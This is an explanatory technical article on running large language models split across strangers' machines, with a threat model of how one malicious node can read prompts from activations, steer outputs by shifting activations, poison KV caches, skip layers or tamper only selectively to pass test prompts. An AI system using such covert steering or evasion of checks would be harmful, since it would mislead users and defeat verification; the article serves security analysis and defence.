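# Pipeline-parallel LLM inference across untrusted consumer machines: the threat model, and why tampering by one node is hard to detect

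## How a model is split across independent machines

Pipeline-parallel inference runs a large language model across several machines. Each machine holds a consecutive block of the model's layers. It receives intermediate results from the machine before it, runs its own block on them and sends the new results on. The method comes from data centres, where it links servers that belong to one company. Since 2022, several open-source projects have applied it to machines that belong to different people and are connected only by the internet. A group can then run a model that none of its members could run alone. However, every machine in the chain helps compute every answer, so any of them can change it, and the user sees only the final text.

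In June 2026, the developer leyten reported a run of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the README of *Shard*, an open-source engine for this kind of inference. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) in 78 layers. Six machines in different parts of the United States held 13 layers each, and a seventh, in Washington State, directed the process but held no layers. Together they produced about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, which is faster than people read.

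A stage is a block of layers that one machine runs, and a node is that machine together with its operator. The client is the user's software, which sends the prompt and receives the answer. The coordinator is the machine that chooses the nodes and controls generation. In some systems, the client acts as the coordinator.

### Why people want this

The first reason is memory. PyTorchKR's *GPU 한 장에 안 들어가는 GLM-5.3 753B 모델을 DGX Station 2대에 나눠* (2026), a Korean summary of NVIDIA's tutorial *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026), puts GLM-5.3 at about 464 GB in a format that uses roughly four bits per parameter. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Shard used the same format. A good consumer graphics card has 24 GB of memory. Even the chip in NVIDIA's desk-side workstation has only 252 GB, so the tutorial uses two workstations. Split across six nodes, the model takes about 77 GB per node,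 which fits on the 96 GB workstation cards used in the Shard run.

Someone with a single card can instead use offloading, which keeps the model in ordinary memory or on disk and loads a few layers at a time. Every token needs every layer, so the computer has to repeat the loading for each token. Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023) puts the delay at more than five seconds per token for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Another option is to pay a company for access to a model on its servers, but then the company decides when the model changes and where the prompts go. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, argues that many businesses would rather have the control and the lower cost, and already own suitable hardware "sitting in offices, in closets, under desks". Belshaw and Watson (2026), in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, have a more civic motive. They object that people who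 use AI every day send their questions to a handful of huge companies, and they planned to have a roomful of participants run one model together on their own computers.

These arguments depend on the quality of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are now close to the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the day on which a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used its own index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Neither estimate counts models that closed labs have built but not released. Still, a user who accepts a model three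 or four months behind can have one that no company can withdraw, provided they can find enough memory to run it.

### What a layer does

A language model first splits the text into tokens, then looks up each token in a table, called the embedding, to get a list of numbers. According to the model configuration reported by the research firm SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.2's embedding has 154,880 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and each row has 6,144 numbers. From then on the model works only on such lists. The list a layer produces for a token is called an activation, or hidden state.

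A layer takes in one activation per token and gives out one activation per token, of the same length. In between it does two things. The first is self-attention, the only step in which information moves from one token to another. From each token's activation the layer computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and of all earlier ones, and then averages their values, giving more weight to the tokens whose keys match best. The second is a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's activation separately. (In 75 of GLM-5.2's 78 layers this part consists of 256 small networks, of which the model uses eight for any given token, plus one that always runs.)

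Both steps add their result to the activation instead of replacing it. With $x$ for the activations that enter a layer and $y$ for those that leave it:

$$a = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

$$y = a + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(a))$$

Norm is a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a workable range.

The layers have to run in order because the $y$ of one layer is the $x$ of the next. Layer 14 cannot start on a token until layer 13 has finished with it. This also means the model can be cut between any two layers. Each layer's $y$ contains the result of all the layers below and has the same shape at every boundary, so the next layer can run on a different computer that has never held the lower layers. For example, meshllm's *GLM-5.1-UD-Q3_K_S-layers* is a copy of an earlier GLM model with its layers in separate files, starting with layer-000.gguf, and a node downloads the ones it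 will run.

For long texts, GLM-5.2's attention uses a selection of 2,048 earlier tokens, and one layer in each group of four makes the selection for the other three. With blocks of 13 layers, some blocks begin in the middle of a group, so their nodes need the selection from the previous node as well as the activations. The model can still be split there, but the message between the nodes is larger.

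### The model as a chain of stages

Write $E$ for the embedding, $M_1$ to $M_6$ for the six stages, and $H$ for the output head, the last part of the model, which turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Then the whole computation is

$$h_0 = E(\text{tokens}), \qquad h_i = M_i(h_{i-1}) \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 6, \qquad \text{scores} = H(h_6).$$

In the Shard run, $M_1$ was layers 0 to 12, on a machine in Nevada. $M_2$ was layers 13 to 25, in Texas, and so on to $M_6$, layers 65 to 77, in Utah. The activations $h_1$ to $h_5$, which cross the internet from one node to the next, are called boundary activations. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, the chain computes what a single large computer would. Each stage has only one input from the rest of the chain, so node 4 runs its layers on whatever $h_3$ it receives.

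The embedding and the output head are small, and systems put them in different places. Petals, the oldest of these systems, leaves both with the client. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two make up less than 3% of BLOOM's parameters, few enough for an ordinary computer to hold. Shard's README is inconsistent about where they go. In one passage the coordinator holds both, while in another the first node does the embedding and the last node returns the chosen tokens. The placement matters to a user who does not trust the nodes, because the machine that runs the output head chooses the output tokens.

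### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user sends GLM-5.2 a prompt of 4,096 tokens. The embedding turns it into a table with 4,096 rows of 6,144 numbers each. Node 1 runs its 13 layers on all the rows in one pass and sends the resulting table to node 2, which does the same with its own layers, and so on to node 6. During this phase, called prefill, each node also builds a KV cache, which stores the keys and values that its layers compute for each token.

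To get the first token of the answer, the output head needs only the last row of node 6's output, which it turns into 154,880 scores. The system can then take the token with the highest score (greedy decoding) or draw one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Shard's run used greedy decoding.

Decoding starts by sending the new token back to the start of the chain, where the embedding turns it into a single row that passes through all six nodes. In each layer, the new token's query attends to the keys and values of the 4,096 tokens before it, which the node already has in its cache. The node also computes a key and a value for the new token, adds them to the cache and passes one row on. After node 6, the output head picks the second token, and the loop repeats until the model produces an end token. In this plain form, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 trips through the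 chain.

*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that prefill is limited by how fast the card can calculate, while decoding is limited by how fast it can read its own memory, because each decoding step does little arithmetic on a lot of stored data. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that a model the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers and 12,288 numbers per activation, needs a 9.6 GB cache for a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. GLM-5.2 needs much less because it stores keys and values in a compressed form.

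Nodes never send their caches to each other, which saves a lot of traffic but means that a node's part of the cache is lost when the node disconnects. In Petals, the client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage, so a replacement node can rerun the old inputs and rebuild the cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this method on a small BLOOM model with sequences of 1,024 tokens, and made one transfer in a thousand fail. A system that restarted from the beginning after each failure slowed from 15.5 steps per second to 0.48, while the Petals method slowed from 10.7 to 7.76.

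### How much data crosses each hop

In Llama 2 70B, for example, each token's activation has 8,192 numbers. Each number usually takes 2 bytes, so the activation is 16,384 bytes (about 16 KB) for one token and 67 MB for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. GLM-5.2's activations are smaller, at about 12 KB per token and 50 MB for the same prompt. Petals halves the size of the activations it sends by rounding their numbers to fewer bits, and its developers saw no noticeable effect on the quality of the text.

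On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, sending 50 MB takes four seconds. There are five hops between six nodes, so a long prompt could spend 20 seconds in transit unless the nodes send it in pieces and overlap the work. During decoding, the 12 KB for one token takes only about a millisecond to send, and nearly all of the transfer time is network latency. Measurements on Petals support this. When Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on three data-centre cards and cut the bandwidth to a tenth, the speed fell from 1.71 steps per second to 1.66. When they then raised the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100, it fell to 1.23.

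Round trips between Shard's machines took 22 to 75 milliseconds, and plain decoding produced only 1.87 tokens per second. The increase to 30 tokens per second came mostly from speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the six nodes check them in one trip, and from running many of these trips at once.

### The systems so far

Petals (2022–2023) showed that a model can run across independent machines. It came out of BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, and let volunteers load part of a model and join strangers who served the other parts. In a test with 14 servers in homes and university labs across Europe and North America, BLOOM ran at 0.83 steps per second. The researchers calculated that offloading could have reached at most 0.18. The project's page, BigScience's *Petals*, lists speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up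 to 4 for Falcon 180B.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced a run to generate a large set of worked solutions for training other models. In June 2025, the company invited anyone with a suitable card, from a consumer RTX 4090 up to data-centre hardware, to help generate them with the open model DeepSeek-R1-0528. Participants could join without a waiting list or permission. The last node in each group picked the next token and sent it back to the first. Because the participants were strangers, the project also had rules for checking their work and withholding rewards.

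Parallax, from September 2025, is mainly about scheduling. It keeps several copies of each layer in the network and, for each request, assembles the fastest chain that covers every layer once, using speed figures that the nodes themselves publish every second or two. A user's second request may therefore run on different nodes from the first. On real volunteer machines, with models of up to tens of billions of parameters, Tong and colleagues measured on average 1.58 times the throughput of earlier decentralized systems. This ratio does not measure how long a user waits for an answer.

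Mesh LLM, which McKelvey described in July 2026, splits a model across machines only if it does not fit on one. In McKelvey's example, the first node takes the first 16 layers, the second takes the next 16, and further nodes take the layers after those. Users can join a public mesh or set up a private one. The user's application connects to an address on its own computer, as it would for a local model, and receives no information about which machines ran the model. McKelvey does not report how fast the system runs.

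Shard ran the largest model of the five and has the best published speed, but it ran GLM-5.2 on six expensive workstation cards. A test closer to ordinary consumer hardware used three RTX 4090s in different states to run gpt-oss-120B, which has about a sixth of the parameters, at around 40 tokens per second. The README's design principles include letting anyone join with one command, but in June 2026 the roadmap still listed that feature as future work, along with payments to node operators and recovery from failures. SourcePulse's *shard by leyten*, an undated tracker page from about three months into the project's life, also listed the open network as under development and dated the last code change to two months earlier. The GLM-5.2 run is good evidence that a chain of machines across the public internet can be fast enough to use, but Petals and SYNTHETIC-2 are better evidence that strangers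 will help run one.

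## Mapping who must be trusted, and for what

When strangers run the stages of a model, the user relies on operators they cannot identify. How much they rely on each one depends on how the system divides the work. We can map this for a given deployment by following one request from prompt to answer and marking a boundary wherever the machine's operator changes. We can then work out what each operator holds, can read and could alter.

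In *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a design called ODSI and map, in general terms, who must be trusted in networks that anyone can join. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and has no official standing yet. They point out that "decentralized" can describe who supplies the hardware, who stores the model, who picks the nodes, who verifies results or who decides on changes. A network can accept graphics cards from anybody while one company still picks the nodes for every request, and its users then have to trust that company.

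### The roles in the GLM-5.2 chain

The table below describes the six-node GLM-5.2 chain. It follows one of the two arrangements in leyten's README, the one in which node 1 does the embedding and node 6 runs the output head. It covers the case where the links are encrypted and someone other than the user runs the coordinator.

| Role | Holds | Sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The prompt and the finished answer | Both as text, but no activations | Only its own request |
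| Coordinator | The list of nodes and a small draft model | The prompt and every token of the answer | The prompt, the answer, the settings and the choice of nodes |
| Node 1 | Embedding, layers 0–12 and their KV cache | The tokens of the prompt and of the answer so far | $h_1$ and its cache |
| Nodes 2 to 5 | 13 layers each and their KV cache | The activations that arrive and those they compute | The activations they send and their cache |
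| Node 6 | Layers 65–77, their KV cache and the output head | $h_5$, the scores and the chosen tokens | Any token of the answer |
| Network | Nothing | Addresses, message sizes and timing | Whether and when a message arrives |

The coordinator has the most power, since it can rewrite the answer without touching the model. A user who runs the coordinator on their own computer removes that risk. Node 1 reads the answer as well as the prompt because each new token goes back through it. The middle nodes never handle text, but tampering there can still change the answer.

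The publisher of the weights and the publisher of the software must also be trusted, although neither handles requests. A node can compare a checksum to confirm that it downloaded the published file, but a match doesn't show that the file is free of a backdoor or that the node then used it.

### Where the system chooses the tokens

A client can keep the embedding and the output head on its own machine, as in Petals. For GLM-5.2, each would take about 1.9 GB at two bytes per number, so a laptop could hold both.

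Moving the embedding to the client adds little protection. The embedding table is public, so node 1 can look up which token each row stands for. Node 1 can also pass on any $h_1$, no matter which machine computes the embedding.

Who runs the output head matters more. If node 6 runs it, node 6 sends back token IDs and could return any text without running the model. If the client runs it, node 6 has to send an activation, $h_6$, and the client computes the scores and decides how to pick a token from them. This does not stop tampering, because a node that knows the weights can still aim for an activation that favours a particular token. But the client now has $h_6$, which someone can later compare with a replay (a second run of the stage on the same input).

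Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 60% and "unsafe" 30% at some point in an answer. An honest node that samples from these probabilities would write "unsafe" in three runs out of ten, so a single answer doesn't look wrong if a dishonest node writes it on purpose. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed and sampling method in advance, moving the sampling to the client, or verifying the scores before sampling. Greedy decoding, which Shard used, also avoids the problem because it allows only one correct token at each step, except when rounding flips a near-tie.

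### What encrypted links guarantee

Shard encrypts and authenticates the traffic between its machines. Someone who intercepts it learns only the size and timing of the messages, and the receiver rejects any message they alter.

Encryption does not show the receiver whether the sender did the work correctly. If node 3 should compute $h_3 = M_3(h_2)$ but sends different numbers, $\tilde{h}_3$, the encrypted channel still delivers $\tilde{h}_3$ to node 4 intact. Digital signatures have the same limit. A signed receipt shows which key signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but, as Wang and colleagues stress, it does not prove that any computation took place.

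According to leyten, Shard's machines use a shared key. A valid message under that key shows that someone in the group sent it, but not who. Tying a message to one node requires a separate signing key for each node, and even then the key identifies only a pseudonym.

### Who might tamper, and why

A node may return wrong results by accident because of failing memory, outdated weights or a software bug. These faults usually affect requests regardless of their content, so ordinary test prompts have a fair chance of exposing them.

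Lin and Zhang (2026) argue in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* that volunteers have no reason to cheat, while paid workers can profit by cutting corners. They point to paid services that have already misrepresented which model they ran. By their figures, margins can be thin. On BeeNet, an early market built on their design, a card's owner earns $0.056 per million tokens. A 350-watt card serving one request at a time, at 100 tokens per second, uses about $0.078 of electricity to produce that many, so its owner loses money. Serving many requests together at 400 tokens per second lowers the electricity cost to $0.019, and secretly running a smaller model would also lower it.

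BeeNet's jobs run on single cards, but operators in a chain have the same temptation to cut corners. *VeriLLM* (2025), a proposal for checking decentralized inference, lists the shortcuts: running a smaller or more coarsely rounded model, stopping early, and reusing or inventing activations. Someone who cheats to save money does not care what the answer says. They save very little on each request, so they have to cheat often, and random checks will probably catch them.

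A malicious operator cares what the answer says. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on auditing AI providers, separates serving a cheaper model from deliberately altering responses to steer a customer's decisions or corrupt their data. This difference in motive limits what penalties can do. Lin and Zhang hold back each worker's earnings for several days and confiscate them if an audit finds cheating. In their calculation, cheating on a job gains the worker at most the price of that job. That is reasonable if the worker cheats to save electricity. But someone who could steal a company's passwords by altering one line of code needs to cheat only once, and may gladly give up a week's earnings to do it.

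Collusion is a separate danger because most checks compare one party's result with another's. If nodes 3 and 4 work together, node 4 can confirm whatever node 3 sent. A verifier can also collude with the node it is supposed to check, or approve results without checking them.

One person can get the same effect alone by joining under many names, which is called a Sybil attack, because new keys are free to generate. Wang and colleagues note that cross-checking two identities doesn't help if one entity controls both. They list deposits, rate limits and track records as possible defences, but each makes the network less open or favours existing members. Lin and Zhang instead audit new identities heavily until they have earnings to lose, and argue that extra identities then give a cheat no advantage. Their argument covers cheats who want to save money, but it is weaker against an attacker who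 works honestly under each name until a valuable request arrives.

### Four properties at risk

Integrity means the answer is the one the agreed model would have produced, apart from rounding and permitted randomness. Availability means an answer arrives in time. Confidentiality means only the intended parties can read the request and the answer. Attribution means someone can identify the node that caused a wrong result.

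A system can have any of these without the others. Everyone notices the loss of availability when a node disconnects. But if a node alters an activation, the answer can still arrive on time and look normal. Even a user who knows that the answer is wrong may not know which of six nodes caused the error.

A missed deadline is poor evidence of a node's misconduct, because the network may have lost the message. Wang and colleagues warn that if a system fines nodes for missing deadlines, an attacker can get an honest node fined by delaying its traffic. They suggest that a missed deadline should normally affect a node's payment or its chances of future work, and punishment should require stronger evidence.

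*An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2026), the first draft, from March, aimed to detect incorrect results and attribute them to the nodes responsible, and did not assume that an attacker controlled most of the network's resources. The August draft does not rely on an honest majority, and states that the basic design does not guarantee correct, confidential or timely inference. Any such guarantee depends on the verification method that a particular deployment adds. The August draft's assumption is safer for anyone building an open network, since there is no obvious way to count the honest members.

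### One malicious node, and how often to expect it

The central case in this threat model is a chain with one malicious node, number $j$, and a model whose weights are public. Everyone else is honest:

$$h_i = M_i(h_{i-1}) \text{ for } i \neq j, \qquad h_j = \text{whatever node } j \text{ chooses to send}.$$

Node $j$ cannot break the encryption or change what other nodes compute. But it has access to the weights of every stage, so with enough hardware it can predict how a given alteration will affect the later nodes' outputs. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another verification proposal, assumes a similar opponent, who can read activations and tamper with weights, activations or prompts, but cannot break the cryptography.

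Suppose that 5% of the nodes in a large network are malicious and that the coordinator picks six independently. All six are honest with probability $0.95^6$, so the chance of at least one malicious node is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.2649,$$

or about 26%. The chance of exactly one is $6 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^5$, or about 23%, which leaves about 3% for two or more. At this rate, then, nearly nine in ten of the affected chains contain a single malicious node. A defence that handles only that case would still cover most of the problem, provided the nodes really are independent.

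The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1% of nodes are malicious, a six-node chain has about a 6% chance of including one, and if 10% are, the chance is 47%. Shorter chains lower the risk. At 5%, a three-node chain like the one Shard used for gpt-oss-120B has a 14% chance of including a malicious node. GPUs with more memory allow shorter chains, so they reduce this risk as well as the delay.

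A user's exposure also depends on how long they keep the same chain. If 5% of nodes are malicious and the system picks six new nodes for every request, the chance that at least one of ten requests passes through a malicious node is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or 95%. Keeping one chain for all ten requests lowers that chance to 26%, but a malicious node in the chain would then see all ten. The fixed chain is better for a user who would be ruined by a single bad answer, while changing chains can help a user who can ask twice and compare the answers.

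Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. One operator running 100 identities alongside 1,900 honest nodes makes up 5% of the network, and two of those identities in one chain can work together. The coordinator may also favour some nodes. Parallax, for example, relies on the speeds that nodes report, so a malicious node that can overstate its speed undetected will receive more than its share of requests. However, 26% is only the chance that a malicious node is present. The chance that it alters a given answer may be much lower, because a careful attacker may leave nearly all requests alone.

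### What a node can read

To be selective, an attacker has to know what the requests contain. leyten acknowledges that a node must decrypt the activations to run its layers, and that these "can still leak a fraction of a user's tokens" to a malicious node. Published experiments suggest that nearly all of the tokens can leak.

In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from activations inside two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method relies on public weights and on each token's activation depending only on that token and the ones before it. An observer can therefore work from left to right, running candidates for each token through the early layers and keeping the one whose activation matches. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a prompt of $N$ tokens, this takes at most $V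 \times N$ trials instead of $V^N$. The researchers also accepted close matches to allow for rounding differences.

They tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six depths, from layer 1 to layer 26. They recovered every prompt perfectly from Gemma at all six depths. They also recovered every prompt from Llama up to layer 16, then 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. A 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes, and small-scale tests with more than 200 tokens also gave nearly perfect results. The same attack on GLM-5.2 would require much more computation from a late node such as node 5, which would also have to run the 52 layers before its own.

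Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) show in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* that an attacker can recover much of a prompt without the other nodes' weights. The attacker runs one stage of a Petals-style chain and also uses the network as an ordinary customer. They submit texts, record the activations that reach their stage, and train a small classifier to turn activations back into tokens. On models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, an attacker with unlimited queries and texts similar to the victim's recovered more than 90% of the tokens at every depth tested. Under the tightest query limit, recovery was above 50% in the early layers but low in the later ones. Luo and colleagues consider 40% enough to reveal the main content of a prompt.

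The KV cache can also reveal the prompt. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered the prompt from a single layer's cache, and each node in the GLM-5.2 chain holds the caches of 13 layers.

leyten plans to place the leakiest layers on trusted nodes. That should hinder an attacker with few queries, but the recovery rates on Gemma and Llama barely fell with depth. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested four practical defences against this kind of recovery and found that none prevented it completely. In a later version of their work, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, propose dividing the tokens of the prompt among several parties. They report that this resists their own attack and earlier ones, but it is a different way of splitting the work from a chain of layers.

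No one has published such a test on a model as large as GLM-5.2, but it is prudent to assume that every node can read every request. A node can do this while computing its stage correctly, so checking the answer will not reveal it. The Petals developers ask people not to send sensitive data through the public network, because the peers that run the layers could recover or alter both inputs and outputs. They recommend a private network of trusted people for such data.

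### Where a wrong answer does the most harm

An alteration usually does least harm in text that a person reads, because the reader can doubt it or check it before acting. This protection is limited because people often ask a model about things they cannot judge themselves, such as a drug dose or a legal deadline, and they have little reason to suspect one changed number in a fluent answer.

Tampering is more dangerous when the output is code that someone runs. The computer runs an altered line as written, with the user's permissions, and the program may stay in use for years. Tests and code review catch some errors, but programmers usually write tests to find accidental mistakes, not changes designed to pass them.

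An agent is a program that acts on the model's output by sending messages, making payments or running commands, and there may be no human check on what it does. One wrong step can also lead to others, since the agent plans its next action from the results of the last. If an audit finds the problem an hour later, the payment has already gone through. Wang and colleagues therefore advise that applications with safety-critical consequences wait for verification before acting on a result.

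Tampering with generated training data can spread harm furthest, because a model trained on altered examples may affect people who have never used the network. *Hail to the Thief* (2026) examined decentralized training in which nodes learn from answers that other nodes generate. Malicious nodes inserted poisoned answers into maths and coding tasks, and some attacks reached a 100% success rate in as few as 50 rounds of training. Two defences, one based on token probabilities and the other on a language model that screened the answers, stopped every attack except one that made correct answers needlessly long. These success rates may not apply to pipelines, because the attackers wrote whole answers, whereas a pipeline node controls only one stage. Projects such as SYNTHETIC-2, which collect training data from strangers' machines, have an advantage over someone running an agent because they can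 hold a batch for days and check it before any model is trained on it.

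## What one node can change

An honest node $j$ runs its layers on the activations it receives and sends on the result, $M_j(h_{j-1})$. A node that tampers sends

$$\tilde{h}_j = M_j(h_{j-1}) + d,$$

where $d$ is the difference between what it sent and what it should have sent. Any wrong result of the right shape fits this formula, whether the operator chose $d$ deliberately or simply ran the wrong weights. For a 4,096-token prompt to GLM-5.2, $d$ contains about 25 million numbers during prefill, and then 6,144 for each new token.

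If node 3 tampers, node 4 computes $M_4(\tilde{h}_3)$. It uses the right weights and makes no mistakes, but its output is wrong because its input was. The same goes for nodes 5 and 6. Even if all three proved that they did their work properly, the user could still get a wrong answer.

In data-parallel training, each machine trains a full copy of the model on different examples, and the system averages the results, so it can discard an outlier. In a pipeline, node 4 receives only one $h_3$ and has nothing to compare it with. *SENTINEL* (2026), a proposal for protecting pipeline training, says that defences built for data-parallel training fail in a pipeline, where errors cascade from stage to stage.

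### Kinds of deviation

| What the node does | Likely motive | What the user may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Skips some or all of its layers | Saving computation | More mistakes in maths and code, or broken text |
| Uses lower precision or other weights | Saving memory, or planting a behaviour | Usually nothing |
| Sends old or random values | Payment without work, or no motive if the hardware is faulty | Garbled or irrelevant text |
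| Shifts the activations deliberately | Influencing the answer | A different tone, topic or willingness to help |
| Alters only selected requests | Influencing some answers while passing ordinary tests | Nothing on other requests |
| Delays or refuses | Sabotage or censorship | Waiting, or an error |

Refusing requests usually does the least lasting damage, because the client can ban the node and use a replacement. A node that refuses only certain requests, such as those about a particular politician, is harder to detect, because each refusal looks like a bad connection and leaves no wrong activation to examine.

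### Skipped layers and cheaper weights

The simplest way for a dishonest node to avoid work is to pass on the activations unchanged. They have the right shape, so the next node can process them, and the dishonest node skips nearly all of its computation. It could also skip just one of its 13 layers, which saves only about 8% of its computation but is much harder to notice.

Research on pruning, which removes layers to make a model smaller, shows how missing layers affect the text. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing some layers made almost no difference, but removing others caused sharp drops on maths and coding problems, while summaries mostly held up. In two of the models, the text stayed largely fluent even where the maths and coding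 scores collapsed. The researchers also tested simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, looking only at the first token of the answer. Llama often got these wrong without one of its middle layers, so the removal damaged arithmetic itself, not only long chains of reasoning. This can be worse for a user than garbled text, because a fluent paragraph gives no sign that its sums are wrong.

Skipping a whole block is easier to notice. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compared ways of skipping eight layers of LLaDA-8B. The model kept 94% of its original score on maths problems and 60% on coding when the skipped layers were spread out, but only 40% and 8% when they could be consecutive, as they are in a pipeline stage. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage instead of writing from left to right, so these figures may not apply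 to GLM-5.2. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that maths accuracy dropped sharply when ordinary models lost middle or deep layers, though models trained to reason step by step lost less accuracy.

A node that runs the right layers at lower precision is much harder to detect. Borzunov and colleagues compared 16-bit and 8-bit weights on three benchmarks. BLOOM's average score went from 70.1 to 70.3, and OPT-175B's went from 75.3 to 74.9. Those tests converted the whole model, whereas a dishonest node would convert only its own layers. It would need about half the memory, and users would be very unlikely to notice. (The Shard run already stored GLM-5.2 at roughly four bits per parameter, which leaves less room to cut.) The resulting $d$ is small and spread over all the numbers, much like honest rounding differences, so it is hard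 for a check to separate the two.

A node can also load different weights. An operator might keep using an older release to avoid a large download, or retrain the node's layers to behave differently on certain inputs.

### Steering the model from inside

A deliberate shift can change what a model says while leaving the text fluent. The evidence comes from activation steering, a technique that researchers use to study and control models. They add a vector to the activations at one or more layers while the model runs, and leave the weights alone. The vector usually comes from comparing the model's activations on examples that show a behaviour with its activations on examples that do not. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give the basic form as

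$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is the tampering formula with $d = \alpha v$. The researchers worked on models they ran themselves, but a pipeline node has the same access to the activations in its own block.

Lee and colleagues wanted models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A plain refusal vector made the models refuse both, so they added a check on the activations that applies the vector only to certain kinds of request. They tested this on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, refused 83.3% of the harmful requests, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of the harmless ones, up from 1.0%. They could also combine conditions, for example to make a model refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions.

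Selective tampering matters most for a pipeline. If a node steers answers about one company's products and computes everything else correctly, a user could run hundreds of ordinary test prompts and see nothing wrong. This is partial corruption, meaning tampering that affects only some requests, tokens or properties of an answer.

Refusal may be an unusually easy behaviour to steer. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) says that adding a vector that reliably controls a behaviour should produce the behaviour, and removing it from the activations should suppress it. Lee and colleagues' vector worked in both directions, since subtracting it made models stop refusing. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists other uses of steering, including improving instruction-following, reducing invented facts and editing what a model knows. Still, changing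 one dose or account number in a long answer requires more precision than making a model refuse, and the refusal experiments do not show that it is as easy.

An attacker who steers a model by shifting its activations also has to get the strength of the shift right. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper et al., 2026) describes steering five models towards subjects unrelated to the question, such as cooking terms in an answer about organising closets. Weak shifts had little effect, and strong ones made the text incoherent. At strengths in between, the models wrote fluently about the wrong subject. The experiments used strengths at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance, compared with around 90 for the same prompts without steering. In Llama-3.3-70B, shifting the activations at one of the 80 layers was enough to do this, so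 an attacker does not need to hold much of the model.

### Why one change lasts

Each layer adds its result to the activation it receives. If $F_k(x)$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, an honest chain computes $x_{k+1} = x_k + F_k(x_k)$. Suppose a node sends $\tilde{x}_0 = x_0 + d$ instead of $x_0$. After $n$ more honest layers, the error is

$$\tilde{x}_n - x_n = d + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \left[ F_k(\tilde{x}_k) - F_k(x_k) \right].$$

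The $d$ at the front is the original change, which the residual connections (the "$x +$" in each layer) carry forward intact. The sum is what the honest layers add in response, and it can strengthen the error or partly cancel it. The influence of $d$ may also fade with depth, because each layer rescales the activations before using them. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that the feed-forward networks add larger amounts towards the end of a model, so an early change of fixed size can become a smaller share of the total.

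The later nodes also store the error, because they compute keys and values from the activations they receive and keep them in their KV caches. A change made during prefill stays there for the whole answer, and new tokens attend to those entries even if the dishonest node goes back to sending correct activations. A check that covered only decoding could pass every node, because each would be computing correctly from what it had cached, even though some of those caches were already wrong.

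In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edited the cache once, after prefill, to make small models write out their reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions rose from 74.3% to 79.3%, though its score on maths problems fell slightly. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) also steers a model by editing cached values once, which adds no work during generation. One pipeline node cannot directly edit the cache in every layer, as Belitsky and colleagues did, but by shifting the activations during prefill, it changes what all the later nodes store.

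A dishonest node's error spreads through the generated tokens to the rest of the chain, including the nodes before it. If a node makes the model write "50 mg" instead of "5 mg" and then computes correctly, the model continues from "50 mg" and may calculate a matching daily total.

A steered model sometimes corrects itself. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B broke off a passage about body positions with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the probability question, but its new explanation still included an irrelevant law from optics. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the rate of successful corrections to 14.8%.

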